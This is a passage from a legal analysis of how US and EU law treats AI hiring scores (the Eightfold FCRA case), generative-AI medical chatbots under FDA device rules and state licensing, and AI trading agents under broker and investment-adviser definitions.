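In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyzes consumer-provided information for employers' internal use. On this account, Eightfold makes a product that employers build into their own HR systems, so an employer that uses it is evaluating its own applicants rather than receiving a report from an outside agency. Eightfold has also said that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers".

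The plaintiffs answer that much of the data comes from elsewhere. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say allows the company to take professional information from LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming site Stack Overflow. They also say that Eightfold keeps applicants' data after they apply and can use it to evaluate them for other jobs, or to evaluate other people. If they are right, Eightfold does more than help an employer read the applications it has received.

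There is less evidence about the two plaintiffs themselves. They allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data and online activity, which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it. A privacy policy that reserves the right to collect such data does not show that any of it went into Kistler's score for a job at PayPal. The lack of proof is not yet an obstacle, because at this stage the judge must take plausible allegations as true.

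It also matters whom the outside data is about. If Eightfold adds Kistler's GitHub activity to her profile, it has assembled information on her. If it only trains its model on other people's careers and then applies the model to her résumé, it is much less clear that Eightfold has assembled anything about her. The plaintiffs rely on both kinds of data, but the first kind gives them the stronger case.

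TechTarget's article proposes that courts ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system, including what data went in and how long the results were kept. These are sensible questions, but the answers don't all favour Eightfold. Employers decide which jobs to fill and what to do with the rankings, while Eightfold allegedly chooses the outside sources and keeps the data. The article's point that software produces output only on request proves little, since a credit bureau also usually produces reports at a lender's request.

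Congress passed the Act in 1970 partly because of computers, so the fact that it predates AI isn't a good argument against applying it to AI. The congressional debate that year included a warning that a person's character could be reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". This history supports reading the Act to cover automated reports, but it doesn't settle which company furnishes them.

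### Fannie Mae's underwriting software

Eightfold's best precedent is probably *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision. Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders and licenses software called Desktop Underwriter, which lenders use to check whether a loan is eligible for purchase. A lender enters the borrower's details, imports credit reports from the credit bureaus, and receives a finding. The Zabriskies had once sold a home for less than they owed on it, and the software wrongly treated this as a foreclosure, which made it harder for them to refinance.

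The Zabriskies won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It gave two main reasons. First, Fannie Mae only supplied a tool, which the lenders used to assemble or evaluate information. Second, even if Fannie Mae did evaluate borrowers, its purpose was to help lenders determine which loans it would buy, not to furnish consumer reports.

The first reason helps Eightfold a great deal. Desktop Underwriter applied Fannie Mae's rules, which lenders did not write, and the court still treated the lenders as the ones evaluating. So a proprietary scoring method is probably not enough to make its supplier a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs' allegations about outside data could distinguish their case from *Zabriskie*, where the information came from the lenders and the credit bureaus.

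The second reason helps Eightfold much less than it helped Fannie Mae. Fannie Mae had its own business with the lenders, buying their loans. Eightfold doesn't hire the applicants; its customers pay it for help choosing employees, which is one of the purposes the FCRA lists.

Another appeals court considered the company's purpose in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp.* (2019). A Georgia state agency rejected a job applicant after a search on CLEAR, an online records service, wrongly showed a theft conviction. The Second Circuit held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency because it had not intended to furnish consumer reports. It had barred customers from using CLEAR for consumer-report purposes and taken steps to enforce the ban. Eightfold would struggle to make that argument about a product it sells for hiring.

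### LinkedIn's reference searches

In *Sweet v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2015), plaintiffs who had applied for jobs through LinkedIn claimed in a California federal court that the results of its Reference Search were consumer reports. The search let an employer find people in its own network who had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time. LinkedIn did not tell applicants when someone ran one of these searches (Mintz, 2015).

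The judge granted LinkedIn's motion to dismiss, with permission to amend. One reason was that the information came from LinkedIn's own dealings with its users, and the FCRA excludes reports that contain only information about "transactions or experiences" between the consumer and the company making the report. The judge also thought LinkedIn published job histories because users wanted to share them, rather than gathering them to furnish consumer reports. The search results also identified possible references without describing the applicant's character or suitability.

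The law firm note *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests that the exclusion for transactions or experiences might also cover AI hiring tools. That argument looks difficult for Eightfold because LinkedIn's users had given LinkedIn their job histories directly, while applicants to PayPal were dealing with PayPal and may not have known that Eightfold existed. The exclusion also requires that the report contain nothing else, so a report that included information taken from GitHub would not qualify. *Sweet* is also further from this case than *Zabriskie* because it concerned a list of former colleagues rather than a rating like the Match Score.

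### The Bureau's guidance on worker scores

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken a position close to the plaintiffs'. In a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores, it wrote that a company that scores workers could be assembling or evaluating information if it uses data from sources other than the employer receiving the report, such as public sources or other employers. It said the same of companies that collect consumer data to train a scoring algorithm. That would cover vendors whose only outside data was about people other than the workers they score.

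The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, after the change of administration, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Built In notes that the plaintiffs are still asking the court to apply the same protections. They can do so because the circular only interpreted the Act. A judge could still find its reasoning persuasive, though after *Loper Bright* it would not bind the court even if it were still in force.

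The withdrawal may matter more for damages. In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company can violate the FCRA wilfully by being reckless, but not if it followed a mistaken reading that was objectively reasonable at the time. Eightfold could cite *Zabriskie* to argue that it reasonably read the definition as excluding software suppliers. The plaintiffs cite the circular as a warning to the company, but the four applications dated in their complaint were made in July and December 2025, after the Bureau had withdrawn it. The plaintiffs could therefore win on the definition and still not obtain the $100 to $1,000 awards for wilful violations.

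### The pending motion

Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California on March 2, 2026, according to AI CERTs. The move helps Eightfold because the federal court has to follow *Zabriskie*, which would not have bound a California state court.

No ruling on the motion had been reported by October 1, 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the consumer reporting theory as untested. If the judge grants the motion because the complaint alleges too little about outside data, the plaintiffs could still file a better complaint. Redrafting would not help if the judge instead rules that hiring software can never meet the definition.

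To sue in federal court under the FCRA, the plaintiffs also need a concrete injury. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that a violation of the Act is not always enough. The case concerned misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, and only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could sue over them. Eightfold's scores allegedly reached employers, which helps the plaintiffs. But missing certifications are a procedural failure, and the plaintiffs may have to show that this failure caused real harm. If they cannot, the case usually goes back to state court.

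### An exclusion for recruiters

The FCRA excludes from its definition of a consumer report certain communications to a prospective employer by someone who regularly procures employees for employers or jobs for people. This wording closely follows Title VII's definition of an employment agency, which the court in *Mobley* held did not cover Workday. If a vendor is not an employment agency because it does not "procure" anyone, it may also fail to qualify for the FCRA exclusion. A vendor that claims the exclusion comes close to admitting that it is an employment agency under discrimination law.

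The exclusion applies only to what would otherwise be an "investigative consumer report", meaning one based on interviews with people who know the applicant. It was designed for cases like a headhunter phoning a candidate's former colleagues. The applicant must consent before the recruiter collects the information and again before the recruiter passes it on, and the applicant has a right to find out what is in the file. A Match Score computed from résumés and online profiles would not qualify for the exclusion, whatever the vendor's status, but an AI tool that contacted references and summarized their answers might be covered.

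Eightfold's main defence relies on its software being part of an employer's internal hiring process, which makes the company look less like an outside agency furnishing reports to a third party. But Workday allegedly became an agent under discrimination law by carrying out employers' own hiring functions, so a vendor that succeeds with the internal-use argument in an FCRA case may find plaintiffs quoting it in a discrimination case. An outside firm could also be both a consumer reporting agency and an agent if it reports on applicants and rejects them on an employer's behalf.

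### Whether anyone sees the low scorers

Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone looks at them. National Law Review reports that Eightfold denies the allegations. The company's argument that employers use the software internally implies that employers choose what to do with low scores. Bhaumik received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying, but that does not show whether a recruiter had read the application or whether the score played any part. Practices may well differ from one employer to another.

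This dispute matters less for the FCRA definition than for proving harm, because under the definition a report need only be one factor in a decision. In Europe, the same dispute could decide whether the law applies to the company that produced the score.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the 2023 case known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the decisions.

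The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

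Article 22 is stricter than the FCRA in one respect. It prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents, and it requires safeguards. The FCRA lets an employer rely entirely on a score if everyone follows the procedures. But the FCRA can apply to a score that has only a small influence on the decision, whereas *SCHUFA* requires heavy reliance. If a recruiter read every application seriously, an Eightfold score might fall outside Article 22 without any change in its status under the FCRA.

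The ruling also does not automatically extend to every vendor. SCHUFA kept its own data and decided how to score people, so it was clearly a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how personal data is processed. A hiring software company could argue that it is only a "processor", which handles data on an employer's instructions, and that the employer makes any automated decision. European courts would then have to examine much the same facts as the American judge, including who chose the data and who kept it.

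## Medical chatbots and the definition of a medical device

Eightfold's status under the FCRA depends partly on why it evaluates people. Purpose matters even more for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates drugs and medical equipment, can apply its device rules to a program only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends people to use it for.

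The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes. "Intended use" means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for outside advisers, lists the evidence for that intent: what the company says about the product, how it designed the product, and the circumstances in which it distributes it, so a disclaimer is relevant but not conclusive.

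The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Moderate-risk devices usually get a lighter review, in which the maker compares the device with one already on the market, and most low-risk devices need no review before sale. By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images.

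### One program and four criteria

Congress narrowed the device definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Among other things, the Act excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians decide what to do for a patient. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets with dozens of examples. Suppose a company sells doctors a program that reads the record of an adult with pneumonia who is not in immediate danger and lists suitable antibiotics.

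The first criterion is that the software must not be intended to analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The pneumonia program meets this criterion if it uses the radiologist's written report, but not if it examines the chest X-ray itself or analyzes a recording of the patient's cough.

The second criterion requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. Symptoms, allergies and ordinary test results all qualify. The FDA expects general information to be independently verified, so a program that drew its advice from unverified web pages would have trouble meeting this criterion.

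The third criterion is that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional. A ranked list of antibiotics meets it, but an instruction to give one drug does not, because the FDA thinks this directs the doctor's judgment. The program would also fail the criterion if the company intended it for patients, however cautious its advice.

Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The pneumonia program could show the relevant guideline, the allergies it took into account and any missing test results. If it also raised an alarm when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, that function would not meet this requirement, because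 the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning in an emergency.

This last criterion is probably the hardest for a program built on a large language model to meet. The FDA noted in 2024 that developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their training data, so they cannot fully describe it to a doctor. A developer could reply that the doctor only needs to check the advice, not understand the model, and the FDA accepts alternative approaches. This argument is convincing when the program cites a guideline that actually supports its recommendation. It is less convincing when the advice depends on weighing many details of a patient's case in a way that no guideline covers.

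Some software that the FDA excludes from the definition of a medical device is a device under EU law. The FDA treats software that warns doctors about drug interactions as a standard example of excluded software. In the *Snitem* case (2017), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications and excessive doses.

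### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA published its current interpretation on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and made a small correction later that month. National Law Review reported that the agency published it without seeking public comment, after the Trump administration promised to deregulate AI.

The main change concerns software that gives a clinician only one recommendation. The 2022 guidance clearly treated such software as a device, but FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that this language is gone. The FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The pneumonia program could therefore recommend a single antibiotic if the others were unsuitable for the patient.

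The blog reasonably calls the change "a bit confusing", because the FDA still maintains that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. So the single-recommendation program remains legally a device, and the agency has only announced that it will not enforce device requirements against it. A later administration could reverse that policy on its own, but it would need Congress to withdraw the statutory exclusion.

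The FDA's examples show how narrow the concession is. A program may estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA will regulate it as a device if it predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. A program may turn a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, but not if it also analyzes the image. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) welcomes the radiology example as a sign that the FDA is open to generative AI that drafts clinical documents. The law firm adds that it is still unclear how the FDA views the full range of such tools, some of which the agency has previously treated as mere administrative support.

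The FDA kept its position on images, emergencies and software whose reasoning a doctor cannot check. It also still considers software a device if it gives patients or their caregivers recommendations about a disease.

### The same question in a general chatbot

If the company released its pneumonia program to the public, the exclusion would no longer apply, because the third criterion covers only advice to professionals. The FDA wrote in 2024 that one focus of its oversight is generative AI products that give patients their own diagnosis or treatment recommendations. That focus makes sense because patients are less able than doctors to spot a bad answer.

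But anyone can ask a general chatbot the same question. In 2024 the FDA considered that the general-purpose models behind these chatbots are not usually intended as medical devices. A company is therefore more exposed to regulation if it builds a specialized pneumonia adviser, tests it carefully and advertises what it does than if its chatbot answers questions about pneumonia along with everything else. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview. That accurately describes current practice, but no statute exempts them.

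This gives companies a reason to make modest claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a harder case than an ordinary chatbot. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI offers help understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two Harvard students for the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer should not keep the product from being classified as a medical device. It says the FDA can consider any relevant evidence of intent, including the company's knowledge of how customers use the product, and that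 a lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis is itself a design choice.

Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for chatbots in general. People are likely to ask about their health when using a product designed around their medical records, whatever the launch page states. But a company can foresee a use, and even fail to prevent it, without intending it. If foreseeable use were enough, a search engine might be a device too. They need evidence that OpenAI designed or promoted the product to diagnose people. Testing how it responds to requests for a diagnosis would be more useful than pointing to the absence of a warning in its advertisements.

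They also say the FDA should be obliged to act, which current law almost certainly doesn't require. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review the FDA's decisions not to take enforcement action. Patients cannot enforce the device rules themselves, because the Act reserves enforcement for the government. So a general chatbot could meet the definition of a device for years without being regulated as one.

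A disclaimer may be more effective under European law, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention how people use the product. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI and patient information, describes the same mismatch as in the US, with general models carrying statements that they are not for clinical decisions while more and more people use them for such decisions.

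### Experiments on medical advice

*Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether general models stay within the FDA's criteria. The researchers wrote scenarios in which a clinician describes a case to GPT-4 or Llama-3, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. The prompts included one or more examples of answers that would count as non-device support. Because the models' answers vary, they ran every combination five times.

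Both models still gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, most often in emergencies, as Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, both of which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous line, which requires training.

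The experiment shows that prompt instructions did not reliably confine these models, but it does not show that the models were medical devices. That classification depends on intended use, and here the researchers supplied the medical purpose. The emergency results partly reflect the FDA's rule that time-critical advice fails the fourth criterion. Under that rule, good advice to call an ambulance can weigh toward classifying a chatbot as a device. Weissman suggests that regulators might treat advice for bystanders differently from advice for clinicians.

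Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share also fell among OpenAI's later models, from 16.5% for GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5. When the researchers tested models on X-rays, mammograms and skin photographs, the more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers.

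*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to report the opposite. Four models each answered 227 real queries from people with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. More urgent cases drew more urgent advice. GPT-4o did most of the grading, and its agreement with human doctors was moderate to substantial.

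The two results are compatible because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Grok 3, for example, gave no disclaimers in their study, yet 89% of its answers in the later study told the person to see a professional, some of them urgently.

Statements like "I am not a doctor" support a company's claim that its chatbot has no medical purpose. Replacing them with advice like "See a doctor today" may make the chatbot safer, but may also make it look more like a medical device legally. The advice is sensible, but it is also a judgment about how serious this person's symptoms are.

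*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomized experiment that measured whether people end up better informed, which none of the studies above did. Researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

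All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages may not describe current products. The gap between how well a model performs alone and what its users get from it is still a problem for any regulator that relies on exam-style tests. The result doesn't support a ban, since chatbot users did no worse than people who looked things up in their usual way.

### A competency test for software

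In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also suggests a "competency-based" review. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the idea borrows from how doctors train, obtain licences, practise under supervision and face periodic reassessment. A device would first take standardized tests of knowledge and safety. Its maker might then have to confirm the results with real patient data, simulated patients or clinical studies. This second stage could catch the kind of failure seen in the randomized experiment.

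A review of general competence would suit chatbots better than approval for one narrow use. Weissman had similarly suggested a route to authorization for "generalized" decision support, but conceded that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of tasks.

The proposal does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also expressly leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority extends to devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

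### Licences to practise medicine

Their doubt arises because, in the US, the FDA regulates medical products while the states decide who may practise medicine. State laws generally define practice to include diagnosing, treating or prescribing for another person, and they make unlicensed practice an offence. Only people can hold a medical licence, so if a chatbot's advice counts as practising medicine, the company that offers it could be practising without one.

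States have mostly avoided that broad question and written narrower rules. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 489, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles, phrases or design features that imply that advice comes from a licensed human professional. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. Under this law, a chatbot may give the same advice as a doctor as long as it doesn't pose as one.

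Illinois went further in August 2025 by regulating what the software does. Its law bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. A clear label does not exempt a company whose product provides therapy. But the law covers only mental health, and a company can still argue that its chatbot offers general support rather than therapy, much as it would argue to the FDA that its product is for wellness rather than treatment.

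Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier categories such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Utah can allow this because a 2024 law lets its AI office relax state rules for companies that test products under an agreement with the state.

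The agreement deals with state licensing but cannot waive federal device law. The Cures Act exclusion does not cover software that decides, without professional review, whether a patient should continue taking a drug. Doctronic could argue that it is providing a medical service, which states regulate, rather than selling a device. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow AI to prescribe a drug only if the state authorized it to do so and the FDA had authorized the software.

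### Who answers for a wrong answer

If an AI system recommends an antibiotic that the patient is allergic to, and the patient takes it, who is responsible depends on how the law classifies the system.

| Status of the software | Who has the regulatory duties | Whom the patient could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | The manufacturer, enforced by the FDA | The manufacturer, unless federal law blocks the claim, and any clinician who used the device carelessly |
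| Excluded decision support | The clinician, under state licensing rules | The clinician for malpractice, and possibly the developer under general law |
| General chatbot, not treated as a device | Nobody under device law, though state chatbot laws may apply | The developer, under general law such as product liability |
| Practice of medicine | The licensed clinician, or the company under a state pilot | The clinician or company for malpractice |

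Device status can limit a patient's ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which arose after a balloon catheter burst and injured a patient, the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), manufacturers have much weaker protection for devices that went through the lighter comparison process. A chatbot company that obtained full premarket approval would therefore take on strict duties to the FDA and might gain a defence against claims by its users.

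A company can also be responsible for an error whose source it cannot see. Many medical products will use another company's general model. Under the August proposals, Covington explains, the maker of the finished device must evaluate it, while the model's developer could choose to file information about the model confidentially with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety independently. Like an employer that uses Workday or Eightfold, the device maker would be legally responsible for a system whose inner workings belong to a supplier. It has more bargaining power than a job applicant, however, because it can demand information in the contract or choose a different model.

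Clinicians complain that if software escapes device regulation because a doctor can check it, the doctor becomes the main safeguard and the obvious person to sue. Health care provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would not help doctors who use decision support software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device.

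### Access, speed and automation bias

The argument for light regulation starts with people who have no good alternative to chatbots. A survey cited by Reis and colleagues suggests that people without regular primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Their only realistic alternatives may be searching the web or doing nothing. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment, though it supports the FDA's two risk scales.

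The FDA has asked whether, as a compromise, it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It is already trying a version of this in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade-off for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it.

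For software aimed at doctors, the main argument is that a trained person reviews the advice. A single recommendation may also be better than a list. For example, if only one antibiotic is suitable, a rule that rewards developers for adding inferior options has no benefit.

The counterargument is that people do not review automated advice as carefully as the law assumes. The FDA calls the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions automation bias, and cites it as a reason to keep regulating software for emergencies. There is evidence that it also affects experts outside emergencies. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions presented as coming from AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong.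 Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 46%.

Software that reads mammograms remains a device, so the 2026 guidance did not deregulate the kind of tool used in that experiment. The result is still a reason not to assume that a doctor who can check a recommendation will catch its mistakes. The concern is greater when software gives a single recommendation, because a list at least prompts the doctor to compare options. The FDA could address this by asking developers who benefit from its enforcement discretion to test whether clinicians notice deliberately inserted errors. The current guidance says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

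## Trading agents and the definitions of broker and investment adviser

On May 27, 2026, the US brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a dedicated account and have them trade shares. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, which The Information described as rapid growth but still few compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. A person who picked and traded shares for strangers for a living would normally have to register as a broker or an investment adviser and would owe them special duties. Robinhood's brokerage companies are registered, but it is an open question whether the agents' developers should be too.

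### What makes a company a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as anyone "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others." The Act does not explain what "effecting" a transaction involves, so courts and the SEC look for activities typical of brokers. The law firm Dechert lists them: soliciting trades, negotiating terms, taking or routing orders, processing the paperwork, and handling customers' money or securities. Soliciting investors and handling their assets usually count for more than the rest.

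The most important factor is often transaction-based pay, a fee that depends on whether a trade happens or how large it is. Someone who earns such a fee has a reason to encourage more trading. But no fixed combination of factors makes a company a broker, and federal courts have disagreed about which factors are enough.

The SEC (2021) announced a $2.75 million penalty against Neovest, a JPMorgan Chase subsidiary whose system let customers choose among more than 360 brokers and send them orders. According to Tonkovic (2021), in *SEC says electronic trading platform operated as an unregistered broker-dealer*, the SEC relied on the fact that Neovest received transaction-based pay and solicited customers. Neovest settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's reasoning.

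In *SEC v. Coinbase* (2024), a federal judge in New York held that Coinbase did not act as a broker by offering a wallet app for storing and trading crypto assets, even if the SEC's allegations were true. The app connected users to outside trading venues, and Coinbase charged 1% of each trade. But users controlled where their orders went, and Coinbase did not recommend investments, negotiate terms or hold customers' funds. The SEC dropped the lawsuit in February 2025, and no appeals court reviewed this part of the ruling.

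Neither product chose what to buy. An AI agent can, which makes both precedents an imperfect guide.

### Lowe's newsletters and impersonal advice

Choosing investments is closer to an investment adviser's work. The Investment Advisers Act, the statute in the 1963 newsletter case, covers those in the business of giving investment advice for pay. It excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage and who receive no special pay for it, as well as publishers of a bona fide newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

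The leading case on publishers is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop them. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority thought Congress was mainly concerned with personal advice, where an adviser who knows a client's circumstances can abuse the client's trust. Lowe's subscribers all received the same text, so he counted as a publisher rather than an investment adviser as long as that text stayed "entirely impersonal".

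Besides being impersonal, a publication had to be "bona fide", which the majority took to mean genuine, disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and "general and regular", which it took to rule out people who send out bulletins timed to particular market events. The firm in the 1963 case secretly sold the shares it was recommending, so it would have had difficulty showing that its commentary was disinterested. Three other justices in *Lowe* thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the First Amendment protected the newsletters.

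The exclusion for publishers seems unlikely to cover trading agents. A chatbot that explains index funds in much the same way to everyone resembles Lowe's newsletter, but one that can see a user's investments and suggests what to sell does not. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the customer's positions, balances and order history across all their Robinhood accounts. The agent also writes its answer once, for one person, so the answer is hard to describe as a publication in general circulation.

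### The staff's conditions for crypto interfaces

The SEC's most detailed recent guidance on software and the broker definition covers a different product: websites and apps that help people trade crypto asset securities, including tokenized ordinary shares. Its Division of Trading and Markets published the guidance, *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), on April 13, 2026. The user must have a self-custodial wallet, meaning the provider cannot access the private key needed to make transactions. The user chooses what to trade, how much and at what price, and the software turns those choices into code that the user signs and sends.

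The staff will not object if the provider of such an interface operates without registering as a broker, provided it meets 12 conditions. Several of them limit its influence over the user's choices:

- Users must be able to change any default settings, and the provider must not solicit specific trades.
- If the interface displays only one way to carry out a trade, users must be able to see any others. If it displays several, users must be able to sort them by objective factors such as price or speed.
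- The interface must not call any of these routes the "best price" or "most reliable".
- The software must follow objective rules that the provider discloses in advance and that others can verify.
- Beyond the functions the staff describes, the interface must not exercise any discretion over trades or the market information it displays.

Another condition limits how the provider is paid. It may charge the user a fixed fee, which can be a percentage of each trade, but the fee cannot depend on the asset, the route or the trading venue, and nobody else may pay the provider for trades. Allowing a percentage fee is a significant concession, because transaction-based pay has traditionally been the best evidence that a company is a broker. The staff's approach makes sense if the main worry about such pay is that it encourages steering, since a uniform fee gives the provider no reason to prefer one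 venue over another, though a fee on each trade still gives it a reason to want more trades.

The remaining conditions require the provider to vet trading venues, treat its own venues no better than others, and disclose its conflicts of interest and how its software works. The provider must also tell users prominently that the SEC does not regulate it in this role.

The statement permits providers to prepare a user's instructions but not to exercise discretion. The staff excludes providers that execute trades, take or route orders, give investment advice, or have access to users' funds.

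The statement gives providers only limited protection. It has no legal force, and the staff will treat it as withdrawn after five years unless the Commission acts sooner. Dechert adds that federal courts may be less lenient than the staff and that state broker laws still apply.

### Applying the conditions to AI agents

The staff did not discuss AI agents and expressly limited its views to crypto asset securities, so applying those views to agents that trade ordinary shares is an inference. The staff's reasoning is still useful for comparing instructions, such as the example prompts Robinhood gives its customers.

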